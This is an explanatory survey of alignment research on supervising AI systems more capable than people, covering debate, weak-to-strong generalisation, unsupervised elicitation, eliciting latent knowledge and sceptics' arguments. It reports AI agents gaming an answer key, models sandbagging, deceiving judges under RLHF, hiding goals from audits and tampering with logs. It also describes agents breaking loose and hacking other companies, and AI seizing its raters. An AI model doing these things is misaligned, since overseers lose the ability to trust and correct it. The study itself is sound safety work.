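A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims: that the agent has become good at the debate game, that this skill implies it is mostly honest, that it stays honest during use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors.

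A theorem about optimal play does not establish the first claim, because training may stop far from optimal play. In one scenario that Irving and colleagues describe, both systems learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because neither tells any. One of them then starts lying again and wins for a while. A system might also never try the arguments that would expose its own errors. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues therefore requires some guarantee that training explores enough of the possible arguments.

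The second claim depends on both the protocols and the judge. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a debate that ends in a premise the judge wrongly rejects will reward the wrong side. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, selecting people who judge well, or identifying the questions on which nobody can judge reliably. They also worry about conclusions that combine many kinds of evidence, since a debate examines only one line of argument. Experiments so far have given mixed results on how reliable judges are. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, debate helped people but had inconsistent effects on weaker models.

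For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues propose continuing to train the agent while it is in use, so that it keeps facing debates about its current work. The fourth claim is necessary because an agent that is honest on average can still be dishonest occasionally. A company running thousands of experiments can tolerate a few false results if it repeats the important ones, but a ministry making a single decision about a vaccine has less room for error. An agent that can do irreversible damage with one dishonest answer would need a stronger guarantee than honesty on average.

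## The view that models can carry human judgement to cases humans cannot check

Even in the best version of debate, a person has to settle the last small dispute. Other researchers hope that people won't have to judge the hard cases at all. The adviser could grade reports on old vaccines, whose effects are now well known. Developers could train a model on her grades and let it score the report on the new malaria vaccine. This hope depends on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. A model that can write a sound literature review probably already represents the difference between sound and unsound reviews. The adviser's grades would then only have to indicate which of the many distinctions the model has learned is the one people care about, which should take far fewer grades than teaching it the distinction.

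### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI by putting a small model in the person's place. They trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels alone. Another copy of the large model, trained on correct answers, provided a ceiling. A student that merely copied its supervisor would score no better than the supervisor. Doing better is *weak-to-strong generalisation*, and they measured it as

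performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 missing points, a score of 0.5. The measure does not show how accurate the student is, since accuracies of 50%, 52% and 54% would also give 0.5.

A student can be more accurate than its labels because some mistakes are hard to learn. Suppose the adviser misgrades 20% of the old reports. If her mistakes are random, no simple rule predicts them, and soundness is the easiest pattern for the student to find in her grades. But if she always passes reports written in confident prose, the student may learn to do the same. In early experiments with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that students generalised better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

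On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. With the smallest supervisors, it recovered about 25%. Adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels, raised that 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. A chain of increasingly large models, each labelling data for the next, improved the chess results.

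The results were worst for reward modelling, which matters most of the three kinds of task for reward specification. The student had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred, and it usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training the student first to predict the text of the replies, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment brought the total to between 30% and 40%, but finding that moment required the correct answers. Burns and colleagues didn't train any policy against these reward models, so the accuracy figures don't show how the models would perform under optimisation.

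Stopping training early matters because a student with unlimited data would learn to copy its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. This resembles the overoptimisation curves of Gao and colleagues, with the supervisor's labels as the proxy.

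### Better theory and automated research

Theorists have since worked out some of the conditions under which this succeeds. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that pretraining is necessary, because a student without it cannot separate the signal in the labels from the noise. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats the supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree. A developer can measure this disagreement without knowing the correct answers, but it does not show that the assumptions hold for a given task, because a student that has gone badly wrong will also disagree with its supervisor.

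A less accurate supervisor can be the better one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that a student inherits only some of its supervisors' errors, and that weighting several supervisors by their own errors can give results arbitrarily worse than the best weighting. An adviser who is right 75% of the time with scattered mistakes may therefore be a better teacher than one who is right 80% of the time but is always misled by confident prose. But finding out which errors the student will inherit requires some correct labels.

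The change from old vaccines to a new one could also cause problems. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2026) ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models answered them. Training on only easy or only hard questions did not consistently improve performance across the full range of difficulty. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports a similar problem for reward models with weak supervisors. The models' gains on familiar data can fail to carry over when the preferences shift.

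The largest reported improvement came from AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes a 2026 experiment at Anthropic in which a model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed and tested their own methods for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

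That figure probably overstates what the methods can do. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a service that held the correct answers, so the test data guided their search. Some agents found correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. When the researchers tried two of the agents' methods on new datasets, one worked for both mathematics and code, but the other only for mathematics. They also applied a method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production tools, and it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they elicited the larger model's preferences poorly, so a better attempt might do more. The search also needed an answer key, so the ministry would have to develop a method on other tasks and trust it to transfer.

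### Labels without a supervisor

If the model already has the right concept, outside labels may be unnecessary. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a set of examples by searching for the labels that fit together best. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), maximises

α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

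where α sets the balance between the two. To compute mutual predictability, the algorithm hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It then adds these up. Suppose four reports carry labels that match the model's idea of soundness, and the model gives each hidden label a probability of 90%. The total is 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.4. If the labels follow no pattern and the model can only guess, the total is 4 × ln 0.5, or about −2.8.

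Labels that call every report sound would also be easy to predict, so the formula subtracts points for contradictions. For example, the algorithm has a rule that A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. It starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, repairing any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the total, and occasionally accepts one that lowers it so that it doesn't settle on labels that are poor overall but that no single change would improve.

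Wen and colleagues trained a model on these labels, and it judged 77.0% of solutions to school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels. For common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. For helpfulness and harmlessness, accuracy was 68.0% with ICM labels and 65.5% with labels from crowd workers. They also tested a task at which models far outperform people, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time, and the model was right 80% of the time without any human labels.

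Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But the scores came from another reward model, so this comparison shows agreement with an existing proxy. The blog task is better evidence that the method can exceed human judgement, because people could not have produced its answer key by reading the posts.

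ICM can only find a concept that is *salient* to the model, meaning one that the model readily uses to tell the examples apart. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. ICM did no better than chance at predicting this reader's choices, because nothing in the poems indicates that preference. A ministry with unusual priorities would have the same problem. Wen and colleagues accept that people must still say what they want and check that the model interprets it as intended.

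*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for both the successes and the failures. It shows that ICM, debate used as a source of labels, and repeated training on a model's own answers all maximise roughly the same quantity, the joint probability of the model's answers. Maximising it improves accuracy when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generates the data well. If the model shares a widespread error, the most coherent set of labels may include that error.

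### When something is more salient than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods of this kind on data closer to real use. They replaced ICM with a similarly accurate procedure that needs less computation, and also tested methods that learn from easy labelled examples. In one test, they added a sentence to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Changing the tense of a solution, presumably a less salient difference, lowered most methods' accuracy by less than two points.

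They also used political statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about correctness, nearly all the methods still produced labels that matched political leaning more closely than correctness. For the vaccine report, the equivalent would be a model that sorts reports by whether public health authorities would approve of them.

Another test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods were about equally confident about both, when they should have been much less confident about the opinions. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports that one method marked every politically liberal answer as correct. These results suggest that if the model does not know what two hundred mixed studies imply for the next decade, its confidence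 would not reveal that it has no knowledge to draw out.

Combining several methods helped in some tests, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training or any other method that fine-tunes the whole model, so their results do not apply directly to the best versions of ICM. They also warn more generally that such failures can go unnoticed. They found these failures by comparing the labels with correct answers, which nobody has in the cases where the methods would be most useful.

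### The diamond and the camera

The central objection to this approach predates these experiments. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. People can watch the room only through a camera. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes a plan and predicts what the camera will show. People choose plans whose predicted footage looks good, so they might choose one in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens.

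The predictor has to represent the theft somehow, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. The developers therefore train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is in the room. They train it on cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in other cases.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's information about the diamond into words. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

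| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A thief covers the lens clumsily | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A thief fakes the footage perfectly | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

The reporters differ only in the last case, which people cannot label correctly. If people label it anyway, they will say that the diamond is there, and training will favour the simulator. If they leave the case out, both reporters will answer every question correctly in training and on any test made of further questions that people can answer. The adviser's choices in the work of Armstrong and Mindermann pose a similar problem, because they fitted several accounts of her values equally well. A human simulator asked whether the evidence supports the vaccine would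 give the conclusion that the adviser would have reached herself.

Better labels may not solve this problem. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the footage truthfully. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would make mistakes on this footage, but one that imitated a very careful observer, who checked for every trick a person could think of, would not. Debate or amplification could help people understand more, and so label harder cases correctly. But training may give the predictor some knowledge more efficiently than human research could, even with this help. A reporter that imitated the assisted observers would still miss a theft that exploited such knowledge.

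Developers could also penalise features that a simulator is likely to have, such as complexity, since it needs a whole model of human reasoning. This penalty favours the translator only if translating is simpler than simulating a person. The model of human reasoning has a fixed size, but translation may become more complicated as the predictor's concepts move away from ours. If simulating a person takes 10 million parameters, the penalty favours a translator that needs 1 million but not one that needs 100 million. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computing time, because a translator can reuse the predictor's work, but they could not rule out a simulator that was quicker still.

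The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from its own contest, include a proposal to compare two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is not. A reporter that only simulates a human would give the same answer in both, so developers could exclude it by rewarding reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could still earn the reward by changing an irrelevant detail of its answer, even if the answer were false.

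These arguments concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a method once they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails, and they do not estimate how often training would produce a simulator. They say it is plausible at first sight that direct translation is the most natural thing for a reporter to learn. Burns and colleagues found some support for this, since their larger student models copied the supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did. But they caution that their students had never learned to predict small models, whereas future models will be very good at predicting what people think. Imitating a human supervisor may therefore be easier.

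### Evidence from inside the model

Since the two reporters can give identical answers, several groups look for evidence in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. A simple tool for this is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the activations. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, trains a probe without labels by requiring it to give confident and opposite answers for a statement and its negation. Both the truth and the opinion of a character in the prompt meet this requirement, and Canavan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the method found such an opinion instead. The method was also less accurate than ICM in tests by Wen and colleagues, scoring 63% on common misconceptions compared with ICM's 91%.

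A probe can be useful without being fully reliable. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* describes SOLiD, a method in which a probe estimates how likely each answer is to be deceptive, and developers use the estimates to choose which answers a trusted expert labels. The ministry could spend its experts' time on the passages of the report that the probe flags. This would not catch errors that the probe misses or that the experts cannot recognise.

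Other researchers train a second model to describe the activations in words. *Activation oracles* take a model's activations and can be asked any question about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tests them on models with planted secrets, such as a word that a model hints at but never states, so the experimenters already know the right answer. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), an encoder reduces the activations to a few concepts without seeing the question, and a decoder has to answer from those concepts alone. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gets its training answers from procedures such as running the model on many inputs to see which ones activate a given feature. None of these methods requires a person to judge whether an explanation sounds right, which removes one reason for a model to learn to simulate human opinion.

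*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes *natural language autoencoders*, in which one model turns activations into a written description and another reconstructs the activations from it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, but the descriptions still make false claims about the text that produced the activations, and further training does not make these claims less frequent. Reconstruction is another specified objective that can improve without the descriptions becoming more truthful.

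### Answers from experiments on the model

Running an experiment on a model can settle some questions that reading its activations cannot. In July 2026, the research organisation Transluce published *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), a plan for training an AI to predict the results of such experiments. This *oversight assistant* is meant to answer questions such as whether a model has an objective it would not disclose. It would first learn from a large collection of experiments on the model under study, then train on harder tasks with checkable answers, and finally learn to answer questions asked in ordinary language.

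Each experiment is a short Python program. Steinhardt's example tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It generates 20 tasks of a given kind and gives each to the model twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once unlabelled. A separate AI judge rates the replies from 0 to 10, and the program records a gap if the replies to the unlabelled tasks score more than 1.5 points higher on average. The assistant would learn to predict which kinds of task produce a gap, and a person could run the program to check the prediction.

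Steinhardt argues that the training data for such an assistant can never be wrong, because running the program produces the answer. That is true of the program's output, but the output may not measure what the program was meant to measure. In the sandbagging example, the program computes a gap between an AI judge's ratings. If the tasks were vaccine reports and the judge preferred confident prose, the program would compute the gap correctly, but the gap would reflect how confidently the reports were written. The plan also relies on a hypothesis that programs of this kind can express any well-defined question about a model's behaviour. Steinhardt supports this hypothesis with worked examples but does not prove it.

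Transluce has begun to carry out the plan and trained assistants with up to 1.1 trillion parameters. Their size does not show how far people can trust their answers to questions that no program can settle. A reader commenting on an earlier version of the agenda, *oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, asked how to train an assistant to recognise cheating that fools even expert programmers, and whether its verdicts would remain reliable once developers optimised against them.

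An assistant of this kind could be most useful for answering questions about the system that wrote the vaccine report. It might predict that the system leaves out contrary studies when the request hints at the answer the ministry wants. The ministry could test this by sending the same request with and without the hint. If the conclusion changed with the hint, the adviser would have good reason to distrust the report, even if she could not follow its statistics. If it stayed the same, she would still not know whether the vaccine was worth buying.

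## The view that no available check establishes the right direction

Every method so far needs some correct information about the intended objective. The stopping rule needs a limit on how wrong the score is, a debate needs a judge who settles the last dispute correctly, and a model trained on easy cases must have learned what is true instead of what people would believe. Sceptics think that nobody can supply this information for a system much more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known case for this view in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that a strong optimiser will learn the errors in people's ratings as part of its target, that people cannot safely grade outputs they don't understand, and that success with systems people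 can check need not carry over to the first system that could kill them.

### Errors that become part of the target

Yudkowsky's argument about ratings is number 20 on his list. He says raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Random errors would average out over many ratings, but a reward model that predicts ratings well has to learn the regular errors, such as the adviser's preference for confident prose. With more data and a better algorithm, it learns those errors more accurately. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised people's ratings would kill the people who gave them.

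That last step is much bigger than the others, and most of *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a published dialogue between two people, is about it. One of them, Eli, asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. The other answers that it wouldn't be, as long as the error is small everywhere. If every score is within C points of the true value, the report with the highest score is at most 2C points worse than the best report, because its own score may be C too high and the best report's score C too low. The bound is useless if a few reports have scores that are wildly too high, and a strong optimiser will tend to find those.

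Eli's correspondent thinks everyday errors matter, even though they do not look lethal, because they determine what the system learns to aim for. Eli once tried to maximise the number of pages he read per day and ended up reading easier books. His correspondent mentions a theme park where queuing takes up 95% of the visit but about 30% of the memory of it. Whenever ratings and happiness differ in training, a system that aims for high ratings scores better than one that aims for happiness, even if it understands both. Once that system has much more power, the surest way to get high ratings might be to lock the raters into suits that press the approval button, or to take over the database that stores their ratings.

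Eli objects that raters would reject such a plan if they saw it in a simulation. His correspondent replies that a system that understands its training knows that the simulated people do not rate it. It leaves the simulated people alone because the real raters would disapprove if it didn't, and the same reasoning leads it to seize the real raters when it can. It can do this without having planned ahead or deceived anyone.

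Eli then suggests that a simpler rule, such as not hurting people, might take hold before the system can model the rating process, and might survive afterwards. He points out that this requires the system to generalise far enough to get from examples of stabbing and shooting to a general respect for people's bodies, but not so far that it infers the process that produced all the ratings.

The argument therefore depends mostly on a premise missing from Yudkowsky's item 20, that training on ratings produces a system that aims for high ratings. The item describes a system that already optimises hard for ratings. Eli's correspondent notes that the item could be true and training on examples of happy people could still work, because the trained system might not aim for the ratings. The experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which o3 favoured its grader more as training went on, supports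 the premise for one model, though favouring a grader is much less extreme than seizing one.

### Grading what nobody can follow

Yudkowsky also argues that an AI's plans take effect in a world the AI understands better than people do, so nobody can tell from reading a plan whether its consequences will be good. If people could foresee every effect, the AI would be weaker than they are in that domain. As a general claim about checking, this is too strong. People can check a completed sudoku that they could not have solved, and they can sometimes reject a vaccine report because of one wrong number. The argument is stronger for plans whose value depends on distant consequences. It depends on the premise that the most important outputs are of this kind and have no short check.

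If so, grading them can make undetected flaws more common. Suppose 60 of 100 draft reports are sound, 30 have a serious flaw that the adviser notices, and 10 have one that she misses. If training on her verdicts removes only the 30, the share of sound reports rises from 60% to 86%, but the share with a flaw she can't see also rises, from 10% to 14%. The ministry is still better off. Now suppose the hidden flaws make reports more convincing, so that each further round of training doubles the odds of a flawed report relative to a sound one. After three rounds, most reports are flawed and the adviser approves all of them. Eli calls this adverse selection. He considers having people rate a fixed set of outcomes in advance, but concludes that the system would then exploit the reward model instead of the person.

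Jan Leike, who proposed recursive reward modelling, expects many current methods to stop working in the same way once people no longer understand what models do. In *Alignment is not solved*, he compares training at that stage to "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". An eval is a scored test, and developers can currently check whether a model's score makes sense by reading what it wrote.

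Yudkowsky also calls human operators manipulable in item 20, and there is now direct evidence that AI systems can be very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than human experts, including world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

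None of these people were grading an AI's work, and a persuasive system may be persuading them of something true. The AI's advantage also seemed to come from supplying more information faster, and coached experts could tie with an AI that kept to human speeds and message lengths. These results suggest that a developer could partly defend against persuasion by imposing similar limits on a system that argues before a judge.

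### The first system that matters

Engineers normally learn from failures. Yudkowsky argues that they can't do this with the first system capable of killing everyone, because nobody would be left to try again. All the evidence must therefore come from weaker systems, and he expects that some problems won't appear in them.

Evan Hubinger accepts much of this view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, but he still considers most current language models pretty well aligned. He says that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the hard problems. Developers have a correct answer to work from as long as a person can read the record of what a model did and see whether something is wrong. They lose it when a system does things too complex for its overseers to understand. The misaligned behaviour that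 researchers had found by November 2025 was also easy to recognise, because the models wrote their bad motives into their visible reasoning and revealed them in invented scenarios.

Good behaviour may be weak evidence of alignment, because a system skilled at hiding other goals would also behave well. Suppose a developer thinks a system is equally likely to be aligned or to be hiding other goals, and an aligned system always passes an audit. If a system with hidden goals would fail half of all audits, five independent passes raise the probability of alignment to 97%. If it would fail only one audit in a hundred, five passes raise the probability to just 51%.

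Hubinger gives two reasons to expect more skilful ones. First, reinforcement learning favours whichever characters a model plays successfully. A weak model may do best by imitating AIs from fiction, where the villains are obvious, but a stronger model may do better by acting as it predicts a real superintelligence would. Second, training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, rewards a system for gathering resources and influence. In early 2024 he gave this second route a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, and he still considers it the most worrying because developers have done so little of that training.

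However, he has lowered his estimate of the chance that pretraining alone would create a catastrophically misaligned model from 5–10% to 1–5%, because larger models have not borne out this concern. Evidence from weaker systems can therefore reduce some fears about stronger ones, but researchers still dispute how far. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how relevant it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. Leike told Transformer, for *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. By contrast, the researcher Quintin Pope told the interviewer Liron Shapira that he thinks alignment "has been basically solved".

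### What Irving and Christiano concede

Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI safety via debate, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by taking turns to state beliefs the other might reject. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of systems far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled high disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim is about what institutions can manage, so someone could reject it and still think the technical problem is very hard.

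Irving does seem to think it is hard. In an interview with Tom Reed of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded two months earlier, he said that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. He thinks the AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes, but afterwards models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. The sceptics describe the problem in a similar way.

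In their debate safety case, Irving, Hilton, Buhl and Pfau argue that debate, a method of scalable oversight, would solve the problem of specifying the right objective if researchers also had good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that training explores enough arguments. Yudkowsky challenges the condition of good human input with his argument from rating errors.

Debate can correct an error that the judge recognises once somebody points it out. If the critic tells the adviser that confident prose is not evidence, and she then discounts it, sounding confident no longer helps a debater win. If she still prefers the confident side, both debaters will learn to sound confident. Irving's programme therefore requires that most of people's errors can be corrected this way, or that there is a way to identify the questions on which they cannot. Yudkowsky's argument requires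 that enough errors survive correction for a strong optimiser to exploit.

Paul Christiano, who proposed debate with Irving and helped invent RLHF, is also pessimistic about any single method. He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he gave the November interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) as a private citizen. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano himself estimated about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down, and a risk of AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%.

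Even if each approach has less than even odds of working, the odds that at least one works can be better than even. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working and their failures were independent, at least one would work 78% of the time. But several of the approaches depend on the same human verdicts, so they could easily fail together. A developer would also need to know which one had worked.

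### Correcting errors early, and checking one system at a time

The most natural reply to Yudkowsky is that developers can give each new system limited work, then find and correct its errors before building the next, so they don't have to get everything right at once. This has already happened to some extent. Hubinger reports that reward hacking in training can make a model misaligned more generally, and that researchers have found partial remedies. One is inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions explicitly allow the bad behaviour, so that training does not teach the model that it is a cheat.

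Correction works only if people notice an error and act on it before it does irreversible damage. The events of summer 2026 support both sides. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account in late July, and the public learned in August that things had been much worse. The world survived and people learned from the failure, as the reply predicts. But learning took months, and Christiano doubts that the companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

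Defenders can also say that sceptics ask for too much, because a check only has to work against the system it checks, not against every possible superintelligence. If people can verify a system slightly more capable than themselves, that system can help them verify the next, and so on. Iterated amplification relies on this idea. At no stage would people have to grade a far superior system directly, which answers the claim that they never could.

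Errors accumulate over a chain of checks, as they do over the steps of a long argument. If each check has a 95% chance of being sound and one failure ruins everything after it, a chain of ten has about a 60% chance of succeeding. This assumes that no later check catches an earlier mistake, which would improve the odds. It also assumes that failures are independent, but a model that inherits its predecessor's blind spot may approve the error it was meant to catch. The same problem affects plans to have AI systems do the alignment research.

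Some checks may not need to improve as fast as a system's abilities. Hubinger argues that a more capable model can be better at appearing aligned in a test but may be no better at avoiding thoughts about what it is doing. He concludes that methods that read a model's internal state need not become less reliable as behaviour becomes harder to judge. He also recommends *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned. Like the models with planted secrets, they let researchers test detection methods against known faults. Here too, a method that finds planted faults may not generalise to natural ones.

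### Stopping, staying within what people can check, or finding better theory

People who find these replies insufficient draw different practical conclusions. Yudkowsky and his colleagues want development to stop. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction that Yudkowsky co-wrote, says that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and calls for an aggressive policy response. The case for stopping depends on nearly all of the argument above, including the claims that superintelligent systems will pursue the wrong goals and that people won't get a second chance.

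Christiano supports a pause for a narrower reason. He wants laboratories to halt algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, they could not safely slow down later, even if they saw a model going wrong. Someone who thinks alignment will probably succeed could still accept this argument, since a pause preserves the chance to correct errors. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a slowdown would be hard to achieve, but that the agreement of fewer than ten people might be enough. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated whether money and effort should go to slowing AI or to aligning it, and reported that their positions converged a lot.

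A less drastic conclusion is that developers should not optimise a score beyond the point where people can check the results. Maier and colleagues' call for a principled limit on optimisation is an example. This conclusion holds if the score becomes untrustworthy at some point, even if the outcome would not be fatal. Under such a limit, the ministry's supplier could train its system on citation accuracy and on questions about old vaccines, but not on the adviser's overall impression of new reports.

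The rule would do little against the dangers that worry Yudkowsky most, because a task can be easy to check and still teach dangerous abilities. For example, it is usually easy to verify whether a program has broken into a computer network. The rule would reduce the pressure to fool judges without limiting how capable a system becomes.

Others want stronger theory before anyone builds superintelligence. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, argues that tests can find failures but cannot establish that a system is free of important classes of problems. It wants researchers to define safety properties in advance and build mechanisms whose guarantees they can analyse before a system is in use. Cryptography progressed this way after researchers defined exactly what it meant for a message to be secure.

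Nobody has a comparable definition of a good vaccine report. Moser and colleagues proved that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else, so theorists will also have to guarantee something narrower, as cryptographers do when they assume that an attacker has limited computing power. Theorists might be able to guarantee, for example, that an agent cannot alter its own evaluation records. But if superintelligence is two to three years away, as Irving thinks it could be, they would have to work much faster than cryptographers did, unless somebody slows AI development.

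## Does training exploit the evaluator's mistakes?

Almost every practical score has errors that a policy could exploit, but the proofs of this do not show that ordinary training finds them. Suppose the adviser wrongly approves one flawed vaccine report in ten. If training does not exploit her mistakes, she will still approve about one in ten afterwards, and the ministry can plan for that. If training finds the kind of flaw she misses, more reports will contain it, and she will approve a larger share of the flawed reports even though she reads as carefully as before.

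Sceptics expect the evaluator's error rate to rise, because a system can learn to exploit regular errors. People who defend restraint also expect this, but only after a period of real improvement, as in the overoptimisation curves of Gao and colleagues. Supporters of debate think training will exploit only the errors that a judge keeps making after an opponent has pointed them out. Those who rely on generalisation expect capable models to ignore many of their supervisors' mistakes, as the student models did in the experiments of Burns and colleagues.

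Wang and colleagues give a general reason to expect exploitation. A score compresses many qualities into one number, so very different outputs can receive the same score. If a reward model cannot distinguish a valid argument from a fabricated one, and fabricating is easier, training will favour fabrication. They expect exploitation to become more serious as models become more capable. A weak model might pad its answers or flatter the reader, while stronger ones might invent reasoning to support a guess, manipulate the judge, or tamper with the tests and logs that the judge relies on. Experiments are needed to find out how often these methods are easier than doing the task well.

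### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Some of the clearest early evidence came from small models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters using standard RLHF, without any prompt or data meant to make them deceptive. They then had people judge answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

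In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The judges could see the passage but had only three minutes to evaluate the argument. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for this task, a general one trained on the preferences of chatbot users and a specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and the judges had ten minutes to evaluate it and could run it on their own tests.

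| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers approved | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | up 18.3 points |

The answers became barely more accurate. After training with the specific reward model, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than guessing between two options. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the judges had not simply received harder questions. The trained models selected or invented evidence and argued consistently for false answers. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

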